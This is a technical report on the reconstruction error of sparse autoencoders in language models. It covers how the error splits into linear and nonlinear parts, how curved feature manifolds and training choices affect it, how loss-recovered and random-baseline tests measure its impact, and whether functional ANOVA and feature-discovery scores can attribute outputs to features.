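The same identity explains the failed test. Suppose the directions in the reconstruction carry a share s of the variance, and all the directions spread evenly over the space. The best linear prediction of x̂ is then s · x, which leaves a nonlinear error of s(1 − s) of the total variance. As s grows, this error follows a parabola, from zero when the reconstruction includes no directions, to 25% when it includes half of the variance, and back to zero when it includes all of them. In this test, the nonlinear error came entirely from missing linear concepts that overlapped with the included ones.

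Unlearned concepts can therefore end up in either part of the error. They stay in the linear part only if their directions overlap little with those of the concepts the SAE has learned. The successful test used about 16,000 directions in a space of 3,584 dimensions, which leaves less overlap than 100,000 directions in 4,000 dimensions. A language model with a very large number of concepts may be closer to the second case. However, the nonlinear error in the middle layers barely changes as the SAE gets wider. Overlap alone would make it shrink, because s(1 − s) falls as s rises once the SAE explains more than half of the variance.

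The regression on the size of the error is better evidence of sparse structure. If the concept directions are orthogonal, ‖e‖² is the sum of the squared strengths wᵢ². If each concept is also either absent or present at a fixed strength sᵢ, then wᵢ² = sᵢwᵢ, so a linear function of the activation predicts ‖e‖² exactly. The prediction gets worse when strengths vary, but not drastically. When each strength follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1, the correlation between predicted and actual ‖e‖² is 0.90. (The paper gives 0.73 because of an arithmetic mistake.) For Gaussian noise centred on zero, the correlation is zero, because x and −x are equally likely and give errors of the same length but opposite predictions.

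The high R² for size is therefore evidence against an error made up only of symmetric noise. It is weaker evidence that the error contains many separate concepts, because a few tokens with enormous activations could also produce it. Delisle and Tan found that a single direction accounted for 78% of the variance in their Gemma 2 2B activations and 70% in their 9B activations. Dropping the first 200 tokens of each passage would have removed some of these outlier tokens, but not necessarily all.

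The 2024 paper attributes the predictable size of the error mostly to sparse concepts that the SAE has not yet learned. Engels gives more weight to the dense explanation in a later thesis, *Towards More Interpretable AI With Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which suggests that SAEs systematically miss certain subspaces and that these contain "inherently dense features". The distinction matters for reducing the error because a larger SAE can learn more sparse concepts but will keep missing dense ones.

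### Looking for structure inside the error

A more direct test is whether an SAE can learn anything from the error. Engels and colleagues took an SAE for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with 16,000 features and about 60 active at a time, whose linear and nonlinear errors were about the same size. They trained a new SAE on each error. The new SAEs left 54% of the variance unexplained for the linear error and 59% for the nonlinear error. They also had a language model describe each new feature, then use the description to predict where the feature would be active. These predictions were about five percentage points more accurate for the features from the linear error.

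Both results fit the idea that the linear error contains more unlearned concepts, but the gaps are small and come from one original SAE. The new SAEs also left more than half of each part unexplained, so even most of the linear error did not break down into a few active features. When Engels and colleagues added each part back to the reconstruction inside the language model, it recovered performance roughly in proportion to its size.

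*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) tries another approach in a toy model where the true directions are known. SAEs recovered some of these directions reliably but not those packed into a low-dimensional subspace. The paper selected activations containing exactly one of the missed directions and subtracted the parts that the SAE had identified. The remainders clustered around the missed directions, and adding the cluster centres to the dictionary partly recovered those directions. Clusters are much better evidence of unlearned concepts than a high R², because dense noise would not form them. In a real language model, it is difficult to select the right activations because the true directions are unknown.

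Some of the error may arise because an SAE's encoder chooses the active features badly, since it does so in one quick step. To reduce the error, Engels and colleagues replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit, a slower search that picks features one at a time from the same dictionary, and kept the number of active features the same. The total FVU fell by 3 to 5%, while the nonlinear FVU hardly changed. Poor choices by the encoder therefore account for only a small part of the error.

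They predicted the error better with information from elsewhere in the language model. SAE reconstructions of the previous layer's residual stream, and of the outputs that attention and the multilayer perceptron add to it, still predicted only 6 to 10% of the total error in layer 20 and 4 to 14% of the nonlinear error. The reconstruction x̂ of layer 20 itself predicted 50% of the nonlinear error, but that figure is misleading because the nonlinear error includes x̂ by definition.

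### Curved concepts

The model of the error represents each concept as one direction, but some concepts need more than one. Engels's thesis reports that language models represent the days of the week and the months of the year as circles, and use these circles in their computations. A feature manifold is a curve or surface like these circles, where each point stands for a different value of the concept.

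The kind of error an SAE makes on a circle depends on how it represents the circle. If the SAE reconstructs nothing in the circle's plane, the error is entirely linear. If it spaces its directions evenly around the circle and activates only the nearest one, the error grows as points get farther from that direction. With four directions, it misses 18% of the squared length, and 82% of that error is nonlinear. With 16 directions, it misses 1.3%, and 99% of that error is nonlinear. But if two features can be active at once, four directions are enough to reconstruct every point exactly.

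Curvature therefore causes error only when the SAE has too few active features or too few directions. Zaher and colleagues checked whether this happens in practice using 844 SAEs from all 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For each layer, they estimated how quickly the error falls as the dictionary grows. They also measured the curvature of the set of activations and its intrinsic dimension, the number of independent ways an activation can vary locally.

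The error fell more slowly in layers with greater curvature. Zaher and colleagues predicted each layer's rate from its curvature alone, using a relationship fitted to the other layers, and obtained an R² of 0.98 for the 2B model and 0.87 for the 9B model. Curvature also changes steadily with depth, so it might have predicted the rates only because it reflects a layer's position. To test this, they held out whole blocks of neighbouring layers, and curvature and dimension together still predicted the rates better than any curve based on depth alone.

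In the released SAEs, high curvature usually comes with high dimension. To separate their effects, Zaher and colleagues trained SAEs on 150 artificial surfaces. Among those with at least seven dimensions, dimension alone explained 82% of the variation in how fast the error fell, and curvature explained 9%. Curvature explained more of the variation in the error that remained at the largest dictionary size, at 51% compared with 23% for dimension. The SAEs reconstructed flat surfaces almost perfectly, as expected, since 32 active features can span a flat surface of at most 16 dimensions.

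The evidence that curvature produces a floor in language models is weaker. Most layers have SAEs of only two common widths, too few to estimate a floor, so Zaher and colleagues could estimate one at only three layers in each model. In both models, the layers with greater curvature and dimension had higher floors. Three layers can be ranked in six ways, so the floors would follow this order in both models by chance about one time in 36. The widest of these SAEs also received less training per feature, and a few had larger errors than narrower ones. Incomplete training could make the error level off much as a floor would.

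An appendix to the paper mistakenly argues that a curved surface leaves some error even with an infinite dictionary, if the number of active features is small and fixed. The error depends on the distance between an activation and the nearest directions, which shrinks to zero as the directions fill the surface. Gao and colleagues had already noted that an infinitely wide SAE with one active feature can reconstruct everything perfectly but would be useless as an explanation. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, also concludes that curvature alone does not establish a minimum error above zero, and that the origin of the fitted constant remains unresolved.

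Curvature can still set a practical limit. With one active feature and d intrinsic dimensions, the squared error falls in proportion to n^(−2/d), where n is the number of features. The six layers have intrinsic dimensions of roughly 15 to 26. At 20 dimensions, halving the error takes about a thousand times as many features. In their conclusion, Zaher and colleagues make only this weaker claim, that adding features reduces the error slowly over the sizes people can train.

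### How curved concepts can crowd out rare ones

Curved concepts can also increase the error elsewhere by taking up space in the dictionary. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat training as a problem of dividing N features among concepts. Concept i occurs with frequency pᵢ and receives nᵢ features, which leaves an error Lᵢ(nᵢ) whenever it occurs. The SAE minimises

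Σ pᵢ · Lᵢ(nᵢ), subject to Σ nᵢ = N

If one feature is enough for each concept, a sparse autoencoder with N features does best by learning the N most common concepts, so each added feature captures a new one. Frequencies in language tend to follow a power law, pᵢ ∝ i^(−(1+α)), in which case the total error falls as N^(−α).

Now suppose that every concept is curved, and that its error falls gradually as nᵢ^(−β). At the best solution, one more feature must be equally useful for every concept. This makes pᵢ · nᵢ^(−β−1) the same for all of them, so that

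nᵢ ∝ i^(−(1+α)/(1+β))

When β is smaller than α, the exponent is below −1, and a few common concepts take up a fixed share of the dictionary, however large it is. The number of concepts that receive any features grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, for example, a dictionary ten times as large covers about 5.4 times as many concepts. In one simulation, a single common curved concept caused an SAE with 100 million features to cover only 3 million concepts.

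This could explain why linear error persists in large SAEs, since the rare concepts would remain unlearned while the dictionary filled up with finer versions of common ones. Nobody knows whether this happens in practice. Michaud and colleagues found that SAEs kept adding directions around artificial circles and spheres, but stopped early when the points also varied in their distance from the centre, which may be more realistic. The true values of α and β for language models are unknown.

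### Errors under other training choices

How an SAE is trained changes both the amount and the type of error. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) repeated the analysis of linear and nonlinear error with SAEs trained only on medical text (about 50 million tokens) and compared them with the general-purpose Gemma Scope SAEs for the same layer of Gemma 2. At the same number of active features, the medical SAEs explained about 15 to 20% more variance. Their error was also less linearly predictable from the activation, so a larger share of it was nonlinear.

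This agrees with Engels and colleagues' finding for wider dictionaries that an SAE with more capacity for its task leaves less linear error. O'Neill and colleagues conclude that an SAE of reasonable size can learn every feature a narrow domain requires. Their measurements do not establish this, because nonlinear error remained, and unlearned concepts that overlap with learned ones contribute to it. The medical texts also shared a standard format, which probably made them easier to reconstruct than ordinary medical writing.

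Delisle and Tan changed the structure of the SAE instead. A TopK SAE uses between 38 and 106 features together to reconstruct the one direction that dominates the variance, so Delisle and Tan removed this direction from the activations before training and added it back to the output afterwards. With the same number of active features, the error outside that direction fell by 33.9% for Qwen-2.5-7B and by 0.8 to 4.9% for the other models they tested. Part of the original error was therefore avoidable and was not caused by the dictionary's size.

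Their method resembles a proposal by Engels and colleagues to give SAEs a small linear channel for dense components. Such a channel would reduce the linear error by design, even if nobody understood its contents. Like the side channel of a concept bottleneck model, it would improve the reconstruction without making more of it readable. This matters little for a single direction, which researchers can study separately. But a channel with hundreds of directions would mostly move the unexplained part from e into the reconstruction, and the lower FVU would then overstate how much of the activation people can read.

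## Does the model use the error, or does the reconstruction disturb the model?

The usual test of whether the reconstruction error matters is to replace x with x̂ at one layer of the language model. The resulting rise in loss is

ΔL = L(with x̂) − L(with x)

where L is the average of −ln p, and p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A second measure, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, compares the two sets of predictions with each other:

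KL = Σ P(t) · ln [P(t) / Q(t)]

Here P(t) is the original model's probability for token t, Q(t) is the probability after the replacement, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary.

A reconstruction can change the model's predictions without changing the loss, and the KL divergence measures such changes. Suppose the original model gives the right token a probability of 0.5 and two wrong tokens 0.4 and 0.1. If the reconstruction swaps the probabilities of the two wrong tokens, the loss stays the same, but the KL divergence is 0.42 nats.

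The loss can even fall. Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *ScopeSAE*, trained an SAE for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct that works on a different layer for each token, namely the layer whose activation most influences the prediction. With 64 active features, inserting its reconstructions lowered the loss by 0.20 nats, while those of an ordinary TopK SAE raised it by 0.10. The KL divergence was nevertheless higher than for the TopK SAE, so the predictions improved but matched the original model's less closely. (The method uses the true next token to choose the layer, but a control that used the model's own top prediction had the same effect.)

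### Loss recovered

Many papers convert the rise in loss into a score called loss recovered. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives a common version:

loss recovered = [L(with zeros) − L(with x̂)] / [L(with zeros) − L(with x)]

"With zeros" means that the researchers replace the whole activation with zeros. A score of 1 means that the loss with the reconstruction matches the original model's, 0 means that the reconstruction is no better than zeros, and a negative score means that it is worse.

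A reconstruction can score 90% and still make the model much weaker. Suppose the loss is 2.5 nats originally, 3.5 with the reconstruction and 12.5 with zeros. The reconstruction avoids 9 of the 10 nats that zeroing adds, so it scores 90%. But the typical probability of the right token drops from 8.2% to 3.0%. If loss falls by a tenth whenever training compute grows tenfold, a new model could reach a loss of 3.5 with about 1/1,500 of the compute used to train the original.

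The score is so generous because it compares the SAE with zeroing the residual stream halfway through the model, which destroys nearly everything the model has computed. Gao and colleagues therefore prefer to ask how much compute it would take to train a model with the same loss. GPT-4 with their 16-million-feature SAE inserted matched the loss of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

Different papers may also use different baselines for their scores. *SharedSAE* (2026) replaces the activation with its average instead of zeros. If the average gave a loss of 7.5 in the example above, the same reconstruction would score 80%. The rise in loss also depends on where the activation is replaced. *Gemma Scope* (2024) found consistently larger rises for SAEs on the residual stream than for those on the outputs of attention or the multilayer perceptron, because each of those outputs is only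 a small part of the sum in the residual stream.

Dividing by a baseline can reverse a comparison. *SAEBench* (2025) scored KL divergence this way for SAEs trained on a normal language model and on one with random weights. The SAEs for the normal model scored better, although their reconstructions changed the predictions more in absolute terms. A model with random weights makes essentially random predictions, so a reconstruction has little to damage or preserve.

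An average over text can also hide where the damage occurs. Anders and Bloom (2024), in *Examining Language Model Performance with Reconstructed Activations using Sparse Autoencoders*, tested GPT-2 SAEs trained on 128-token passages. Both the reconstruction and the loss became much worse on longer passages. On Lambada, a test in which the model must predict the last word of a passage, replacing layer 10 or layer 11 gave about the same loss, but accuracy was lower for layer 11.

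### Is the error worse than random noise?

If the error were only noise, a random vector of the same length should harm the model's predictions about as much. In 2024, Wes Gurnee tested this on the residual stream of GPT-2, using 2 million tokens. For each activation, Gurnee compared the SAE's reconstruction with a random point at the same distance from the original. The reconstruction raised the loss and the KL divergence about 2 to 4.5 times as much, depending on the layer. The gap remained when Gurnee replaced the activation of only one token, so it was not caused by errors building up across tokens. It was also not due to reconstructions being shorter than the original activations.

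The comparison depends on how one draws the random vectors. Gurnee's were equally likely to point in any direction, but real activations vary much more along some directions than others. Suppose activations have 1,000 entries, half of their variance lies along ten directions, and later layers respond only to those ten. A vector drawn evenly from all directions has on average 1% of its squared length along the ten. A vector drawn with the covariance of real activations has 50% on average, so it would disturb the model far more at the same length.

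Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, found that GPT-2 was much less sensitive to directions drawn uniformly at random. They preferred to move x towards another vector v, either a real activation or a random vector with realistic mean and covariance. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, pointed out that this also removes part of x, because it adds a multiple of v − x, and that the removal causes much of the damage. They therefore changed the baseline to move x along the difference between two vectors unrelated to it.

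| Direction of the random change | What a fair comparison with the SAE error assumes |
|---|---|
| Any direction, all equally likely | The error favours no direction |
| From x towards a random vector with realistic mean and covariance | The error removes part of x and otherwise varies as activations do |
| From x towards another real activation | The error removes part of x and adds features from elsewhere |
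| Difference between two random vectors with realistic covariance | The error varies as activations do, and the covariance describes them well enough |
| Difference between two other real activations | The error resembles a mixture of real features, some with negative strengths |

Most of the gap closed against the last two baselines. In layer 6, SAE reconstructions and random changes had nearly the same effect, but the match varied considerably between layers, and Lee and Heimersheim do not explain why. Engels and colleagues say the follow-up work shows that the effect "disappears", which is slightly too strong.

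None of these baselines exactly matches SAE error. The linear error in the Gemma 2 SAEs points partly in the direction of x, so leaving it out removes part of x. SAE training also favors reproducing the directions with the most variance, so the error probably has a different covariance from the activations. Random vectors with the covariance of the error would be a closer comparison.

Even so, the reply weakens only the claim that SAE errors are unusually harmful. The difference between two real activations consists of things the model represents, so an error that does as much damage is hard to dismiss as noise.

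### Adding back each part of the error

At layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues found that the linear and nonlinear errors each affect performance roughly in proportion to their size. They inserted x̂ plus one of the two parts and measured how much this reduced the rise in loss caused by x̂ alone. They compared this reduction with the part's size, measured by its length and by the variance it restored. For example, if x̂ alone raises the loss by 0.20 nats and a part holds half of the missing variance, adding that part should bring the rise down to about 0.10 nats.

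The linear error may have contributed slightly more than its share. Both parts affect the predictions, but any two errors would do so in proportion to their size if the model were about equally sensitive to both, so the test provides little evidence about what either part contains.

The run that adds the nonlinear error to x̂ is more informative. Since this error equals Ax − x̂ for a fixed matrix A, the sum is Ax, a linear map of the original activation. This map is usually invertible, in which case Ax contains all the information in x. The loss still rises because the later layers have fixed weights and cannot undo the map. For example, if a map halves one entry of a vector, no information is lost, but a layer that adds this entry to another now gets a different sum. A rise in loss therefore does not necessarily mean that information is missing.

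### When variance and predictions disagree

For SAEs of the same kind, a smaller error usually means less damage. Gao and colleagues fixed the number of active features and found that, as the dictionary grew, the rise in loss and the KL divergence both followed a power law in the squared error. The relationship doesn't hold across training methods. Lee and Heimersheim note that end-to-end SAEs, which train on the model's predictions, typically have a large reconstruction error but a low KL divergence.

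*Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) trained SAEs in the ordinary way and added the KL divergence to the objective only for the last 25 million tokens, which cut the rise in loss by 20 to 50%. Other corrections gave similar gains, but combining them added little, which suggests they all fix the same problem. Part of the usual rise in loss is therefore avoidable and does not reflect a limit on what SAEs can represent.

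Ordinary SAEs trained separately on several layers also encode some of the same information repeatedly, because much of each activation carries over from earlier layers. In *ReSAE*, Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026) first predict a layer's activation from an earlier layer with a linear map and a constant, then train the SAE only on what this prediction misses. To reconstruct the full activation, they make the same prediction from the earlier layer's reconstruction and add the SAE's output.

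They replaced four layers of Pythia-1.4B at once. These "residualised" SAEs explained 78.0 to 86.4% of the variance, depending on the number of active features, against 82.3 to 90.2% for ordinary SAEs. Yet the residualised SAEs preserved the loss better than ordinary ones at every setting when each SAE received activations from an undisturbed run. With 320 active features per layer, the loss was 2.398, compared with 2.260 for the original model.

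In a harder test, each SAE received activations that the earlier replacements had already altered. On Pythia, ordinary SAEs did better with very few active features, while residualised SAEs did better with 160 or 320. On Gemma 2 9B, with 160 active features, residualised SAEs raised the loss by 0.74 to 1.09 nats, about half the 1.59 to 2.37 nats for ordinary SAEs. Replacing several layers still does serious damage, even with residualised SAEs.

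The comparison is imperfect because a residualised reconstruction of a late layer also uses the features active in the earlier selected layers, so it can use more features in total than an ordinary one. The reported explained variance also covers all the selected layers together, but when the inputs come from an undisturbed run, the loss depends only on the last replacement, because each replacement overwrites the residual stream that later layers read. The results show that overall explained variance is a poor guide to the loss, but they don't show how the two compare at a single layer.

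Explained variance is unreliable even for a single SAE when outliers called massive activations are present, because they can concentrate nearly all the variance in one direction. Delisle and Tan measured the Qwen-Scope SAEs on unfiltered text and found that the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) outside the dominant direction was typically about 99 times the overall FVU. At the early and middle layers they tested, removing the roughly 0.8% of activations with extreme lengths brought the ratio close to 1.

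The choice of measure can also change which SAE looks better. Delisle and Tan trained one on Qwen-2.5-7B activations rescaled to make their variance more even across directions. Its total error was 2.4 times that of a standard SAE, but its error outside the dominant direction was 39.4% smaller. Their other remedy, handling the dominant direction separately, reduced the damage to the model's predictions by up to 44%.

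### Damage from unnatural activations

A reconstruction may also disturb the model by putting it in a state that no real text produces. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) compared natural activations with those produced by SAE reconstruction and two other kinds of intervention, and found measurable differences in all three cases.

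Some of these differences are harmless. If the next layer only adds two entries, raising one by 1 and lowering the other by 1 doesn't change the sum. Other differences activate what Grant and colleagues call hidden pathways, which are parts of the network that stay inactive on natural inputs of the relevant kind. In their example, a small network assigns an input to class A when the sum of three units is positive. Natural inputs from class A activate the first or second unit, those from class B activate none, and neither class activates the third. Grant and colleagues took an activation from class B and added the average difference between the classes. The network then assigned it to class A entirely because of the third unit, not because the edit had supplied what normally identifies that class.

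Delisle and Tan found a related problem when they removed single features from SAE reconstructions. The features that rebuild the dominant direction also have components in other directions that cancel when the features are added. Suppose two features with directions (1, 0.3) and (1, −0.3) both have strength 5, so they add up to (10, 0). Removing the second feature leaves (5, 1.5), so the second coordinate changes from 0 to 1.5.

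To see which change raised the loss, they kept the dominant direction intact and removed only the features' components outside it. Across four models, this reproduced 88 to 100% of the average rise in loss from removing the whole features. Those features had ranked among the 50 most important in each model, largely because removing them disturbed this cancellation. A causal claim based on their removal would therefore reflect how the SAE divided up the activation more than how the language model works.

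The model's output may also be unusually sensitive to small changes in a reconstruction. Heimersheim and Mendel found that real activations in GPT-2 sit on plateaus, where small random changes hardly affect the output until they reach a certain size. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) built artificial activations from SAE features, matching some statistics of real ones, and found no such plateaus. This is only indirect evidence about what happens when x̂ replaces x, because the artificial activations were new combinations of features and not reconstructions of real activations.

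### What the change in loss can establish

Replacing x with x̂ sets the error e to zero and leaves everything else in the activation unchanged. A rise in loss therefore shows that e changes the output, but not that e carries information about the text. If e were the same vector for every token, it would carry none, but removing it would still shift the input to every later layer. The rise also does not show which concepts are missing, or how much of the damage comes from hidden pathways that the reconstruction has activated.

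A negligible rise in loss is weak evidence that the model does not use the error. Grant and colleagues construct a case in which an edit changes the answer in some contexts but not in others, so a test on one collection of text can miss the effect. Rare behaviour is especially easy to miss. If the error matters for only one token in 10,000, and leaving it out raises the loss on that token by 5 nats, the average loss rises by 0.0005 nats, less than a hundredth of the smallest rise Delisle and Tan measured in nine models.

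## Do the guarantees of functional ANOVA carry over to sparse autoencoders?

Replacing an activation with its reconstruction can show that the error matters, but it does not divide the output between the features and the error. Functional ANOVA makes this kind of division for tabular models, and the division is unique under certain conditions. To apply it to an SAE, we can treat the feature strengths z and the error e as two inputs to the rest of the language model. Derivations below without a cited source are this report's own.

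### What the theory needs

| Functional ANOVA needs | Tabular model | SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Input variables fixed in advance | Age, income and so on | Training creates the features, and another run may create different ones |
| A stated distribution of inputs | A table of records | Activations on a chosen collection of text |
| An output with finite variance | Usually met | Usually met |
| No exact dependence between inputs | Sometimes fails | Fails, because z and e come from the same activation |

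The last condition is the biggest problem. Ferrere and colleagues prove uniqueness for continuous inputs whose density stays between two positive constants throughout a box. An SAE cannot meet this condition because z and e are both computed from an activation that has fewer entries than they do together. In Gemma 2 2B, an activation has 2,304 entries, while z and e together have 18,688 with a dictionary of 16,384 features. Almost every combination of values in the box is therefore impossible.

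Il Idrissi and colleagues allow more dependence. They require that, for two groups with no inputs in common, only constants can be computed exactly from each group alone. A TopK SAE violates this condition even before the error term is included. Exactly k features are normally active on each token, so whether one feature is active can be computed from all the others.

The individual effects are therefore not unique. Suppose k is 64, and we add 0.1 to each feature's effect whenever that feature is active. Every prediction rises by 6.4, and lowering the constant by 6.4 restores the original predictions. Requiring each effect to average zero does not make the effects unique, because the shifts still cancel after we subtract their averages.

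### The output as a function of features and error

Treating all the features as one group avoids having to divide the output among them. Let F be everything that the language model computes after the layer in question, and let y be one output, such as the model's score for a particular next token. For simplicity, suppose that y depends on only one activation. Then

y = F(x) = F(W_dec z + b_dec + e) = G(z, e)

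and functional ANOVA would write

G(z, e) = g₀ + g_z(z) + g_e(e) + g_ze(z, e)

The last term is the interaction between the features and the error. If z and e were independent fair coins and a later neuron fired only when both were 1, the features, the error and the interaction would each account for a third of the neuron's variance, as in the earlier AND example.

In an SAE, however, e can contain an exact copy of z. Take an SAE with one feature, whose direction d has length 1, and suppose that it returns only 90% of the true strength, so that z = 0.9(d · x) when d · x is positive and z = 0 otherwise. When the feature is active, the error keeps the other 10%:

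d · e = 0.1(d · x) = z/9, so z = 9(d · e)

When the feature is inactive, d · e is zero or negative, so we can also infer from e that z is 0. The error therefore determines z, and because x = zd + e, it determines the whole activation. Every output is then a function of e alone, so one could attribute it entirely to the error.

With more features, the same thing happens among tokens that have the same active features, unless the SAE perfectly reproduces changes along some direction. Later layers may be unable to recover z from such a faint trace, but the uniqueness theorems concern exact information, even when it is faint.

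| Part of the output | Formula | When it has a single value |
|---|---|---|
| Average | g₀ = E[y] | Always |
| What the features predict | E[y given z] − g₀ | Always |
| What they leave unpredicted | y − E[y given z] | Always |
| Separate effects of z and e | g_z and g_e | Only if no function of z is perfectly, or almost perfectly, correlated with a function of e |
| Interaction | y minus the best sum of a function of z and a function of e | Always, but it is zero if e determines z |

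The split in the second and third rows works for any SAE. It assigns to the features everything they can predict and leaves the rest as the residual. Putting the features first is a choice, just as Ferrere and colleagues choose to favor simple terms when their data have missing combinations.

### Purifying the error against the features

To purify the error, let m(z) be its average on tokens with feature strengths z, and move this average into the reconstruction:

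x = [x̂ + m(z)] + [e − m(z)]

The first bracket equals E[x given z], the reconstruction from the features with the lowest mean squared error. The second averages to zero at every value of z, so it is pure. The activation does not change.

An earlier example had a single concept with strengths 0, 1, 2 and 3, each equally common, and an SAE that set strengths below 2 to zero. When z is 0, the true strength is 0 or 1, so m(0) = 0.5. Adding 0.5 to the reconstruction whenever z is 0 halves the average squared error, from 0.25 to 0.125. An ordinary decoder cannot make this correction exactly, because it would have to return 0.5, 2 and 3 when z is 0, 2 and 3, and those points do not lie on a line.

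Purifying the activation does not purify the output, because later layers are nonlinear. Suppose they square a number x = z + u, where z is the reconstruction and the error u is 1 or −1 with equal probability whatever the value of z. The error is already pure, but the average output at a given z is z² + 1, while the reconstruction gives z². A claim about outputs therefore requires purifying the output y, using E[y | z].

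The errors of real SAEs are not pure. A linear function of the reconstruction predicts about half of the nonlinear error that Engels and colleagues measured in one layer of Gemma 2 9B. Since the reconstruction depends only on z, the average nonlinear error must vary with z. They caution that this is partly a result of how the nonlinear error is defined.

The definition in fact guarantees a correlation. The nonlinear error is n = Ax − x̂, where A is the matrix that best predicts x̂ from x, so n is uncorrelated with x. It follows that

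Cov(n, x̂) = Cov(n, Ax − n) = −Cov(n, n)

The right side is zero only if n is constant, so a nonlinear error that varies can never be pure. This impurity comes from how Engels and colleagues split the error and is not evidence of anything hidden in the language model.

### Modelling the error as combinations of features

In practice, almost no two tokens have the same feature strengths, so researchers have to estimate m(z) with a fitted model. Claflin (2026) does this for another purpose in *Feature Integration Spaces*. Claflin hypothesizes that activations encode both which concepts are present and how they combine. For example, "surprise" means something different with "birthday" than with "diagnosis". If the hypothesis is right, an SAE's error should contain information about combinations of its features.

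Claflin trained an SAE with 50,000 features on the middle layer of OpenLLaMA-3B, then trained a second model to predict the SAE's reconstruction error from the features. The second model has a linear part and a nonlinear part built from products of pairs of features. On held-out text, the second model reduced the error by 23%, from 0.367 to 0.281. The linear part supplied 95.5% of the correction and the nonlinear part 4.5%.

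These proportions only weakly support the hypothesis. If the linear part receives the same active features as the decoder, it can only change the directions that the decoder adds up, so it contains no combinations. Some of the gain may also come from a poor baseline. The original SAE's reported loss was 0.136, but the comparison kept only the 250 strongest features, which raised it to 0.367. A decoder trained with more active features would need different directions to work well with fewer.

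Training both models together reduced the error by 41.3%, from 0.275 for an SAE alone to 0.162. In the joint model, the linear part alone reduced the KL divergence from the original model's predictions by 50.9%, and the nonlinear part alone reduced it by 8.6%. Together they reduced it by 51.9%, one percentage point more than the linear part alone.

Claflin found more direct evidence by training another SAE inside the nonlinear part and changing one of its features. This changed the scores of formal and emotional words in a way that the separate effects of formality and emotion did not explain (p = 0.027). But Claflin chose this feature from 7,500 because it responded most strongly to the experimental conditions, so the result needs replication.

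### Why purification does not give the effect of an edit

Suppose there is one feature and a one-dimensional error, with

y = z + e

e = 0.5z + u

where u is independent of z and averages zero. Substituting the second equation into the first gives y = 1.5z + u. A regression of y on z alone therefore gives a slope of 1.5. Since u is pure, purification gives the same result. But if someone raises z by 1 and holds e fixed, y rises by only 1.

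The slope of 1.5 includes the effect of the error e, just as a projected coefficient can include the effect of a correlated input that only the network receives. Steering normally leaves e unchanged, so the effect of steering is 1. An edit would produce the full 1.5 only if it also raised e by 0.5. If e were −1.5z + u, the regression slope would be −0.5 while the effect of steering would still be +1, so the slope can even have the wrong sign. Purification therefore determines an association between the features and the output, which may differ from a feature's causal effect.

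The share of the output that belongs to the features also depends on the method. Let z and u be normal, with variances of 1 and 0.25:

| Method | Features' share of variance | Error's share |
|---|---|---|
| Assign to the features all they can predict | 90% | 10% |
| Functional ANOVA with z and e as two inputs | 60% | 40% |
| Assign to the error all it can predict | 20% | 80% |

The correlation between z and e is 0.71, which is below 1, so functional ANOVA has a unique solution here. Because y is a plain sum of z and e, that solution gives z its causal slope of 1.

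### What feature-discovery scores measure

Researchers often look for features whose activity correlates with a behaviour, then edit those features to change the behaviour. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, study the gap between the two steps. For an activation H and an edit Δ, they define the edit's first-order effect on the output F as

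α = E[Δ(H) · ∇F(H)]

The gradient ∇F measures how the output responds to a small change in each entry of the activation. They compare α with ρ, the change that a linear regression would predict from natural text, and prove that

ρ − α = Stein residual + omitted-variable term − edit–gradient covariance

The Stein residual arises when the response is curved, so that the slope fitted across prompts differs from the average local slope. The omitted-variable term arises when other parts of the activation usually change along with the feature but the edit does not change them. The covariance matters when the size of an edit varies between prompts, as when someone sets a feature to zero.

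In the example with y = z + e, the whole gap of 0.5 is the omitted-variable term. In a more extreme case from Guo and colleagues, an activation has two equal entries and the later layers use only the second. A regression on the first entry predicts an effect of 1, but editing that entry has no effect.

They also prove that natural activations and outputs generally cannot determine the effect of an edit unless one restricts the functions that the model might compute. For example, if an activation's two entries, x₁ and x₂, are always equal, the functions x₁, x₂ and 5x₁ − 4x₂ agree on every natural activation. Raising x₁ alone by one unit changes them by 1, 0 and 5. A more sophisticated correlation or significance test would not distinguish between these functions, but the gradient can because it is computed from the model itself.

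The gap is large in real models. Guo and colleagues tested SAEs for GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B on tasks such as naming a country's capital. For features that an association-based method selected, the typical effect was only 3 to 5% of the regression coefficient. When setting a single feature to zero changed the output, the gradient predicted the direction of the change in 91 to 97% of cases, compared with 17 to 35% for the regression.

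The second comparison somewhat disadvantages the regression. The regression used only the final token of each prompt, so it predicted no change for features active only on earlier tokens, and the comparison counted each of those predictions as a wrong direction. Each group also had at most eleven test prompts, which makes regression slopes noisy, although the main conclusion held up in the paper's checks for sampling noise. The gradient predicted the effects of small edits almost perfectly but failed for most features when the edit was five times the feature's largest observed strength.

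Because all these edits leave the SAE's error in place, the causal claims they support need neither a pure residual nor a small one.

### Why a perfect reconstruction is not enough

Even if e were always zero, so that x̂ equaled x and nothing was left to purify, the features could still be arbitrary. Delisle and Tan prove that infinitely many TopK SAEs can reconstruct a one-dimensional signal exactly, and that two of them can have almost unrelated features.

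Suppose every activation is a positive multiple of (1, 0, 0). One SAE could use the directions (0.1, 0.995, 0) and (0.1, −0.995, 0), and another (0.1, 0, 0.995) and (0.1, 0, −0.995), all of length 1 up to rounding. Either SAE reconstructs (1, 0, 0) exactly when both of its features have strength 5, because the components perpendicular to (1, 0, 0) cancel. But any direction from the first SAE has a cosine similarity of only 0.01 with any from the second. Removing one feature from either SAE leaves a squared error of 25, because the other feature's perpendicular component is no longer canceled, while removing both leaves a squared error of 1.

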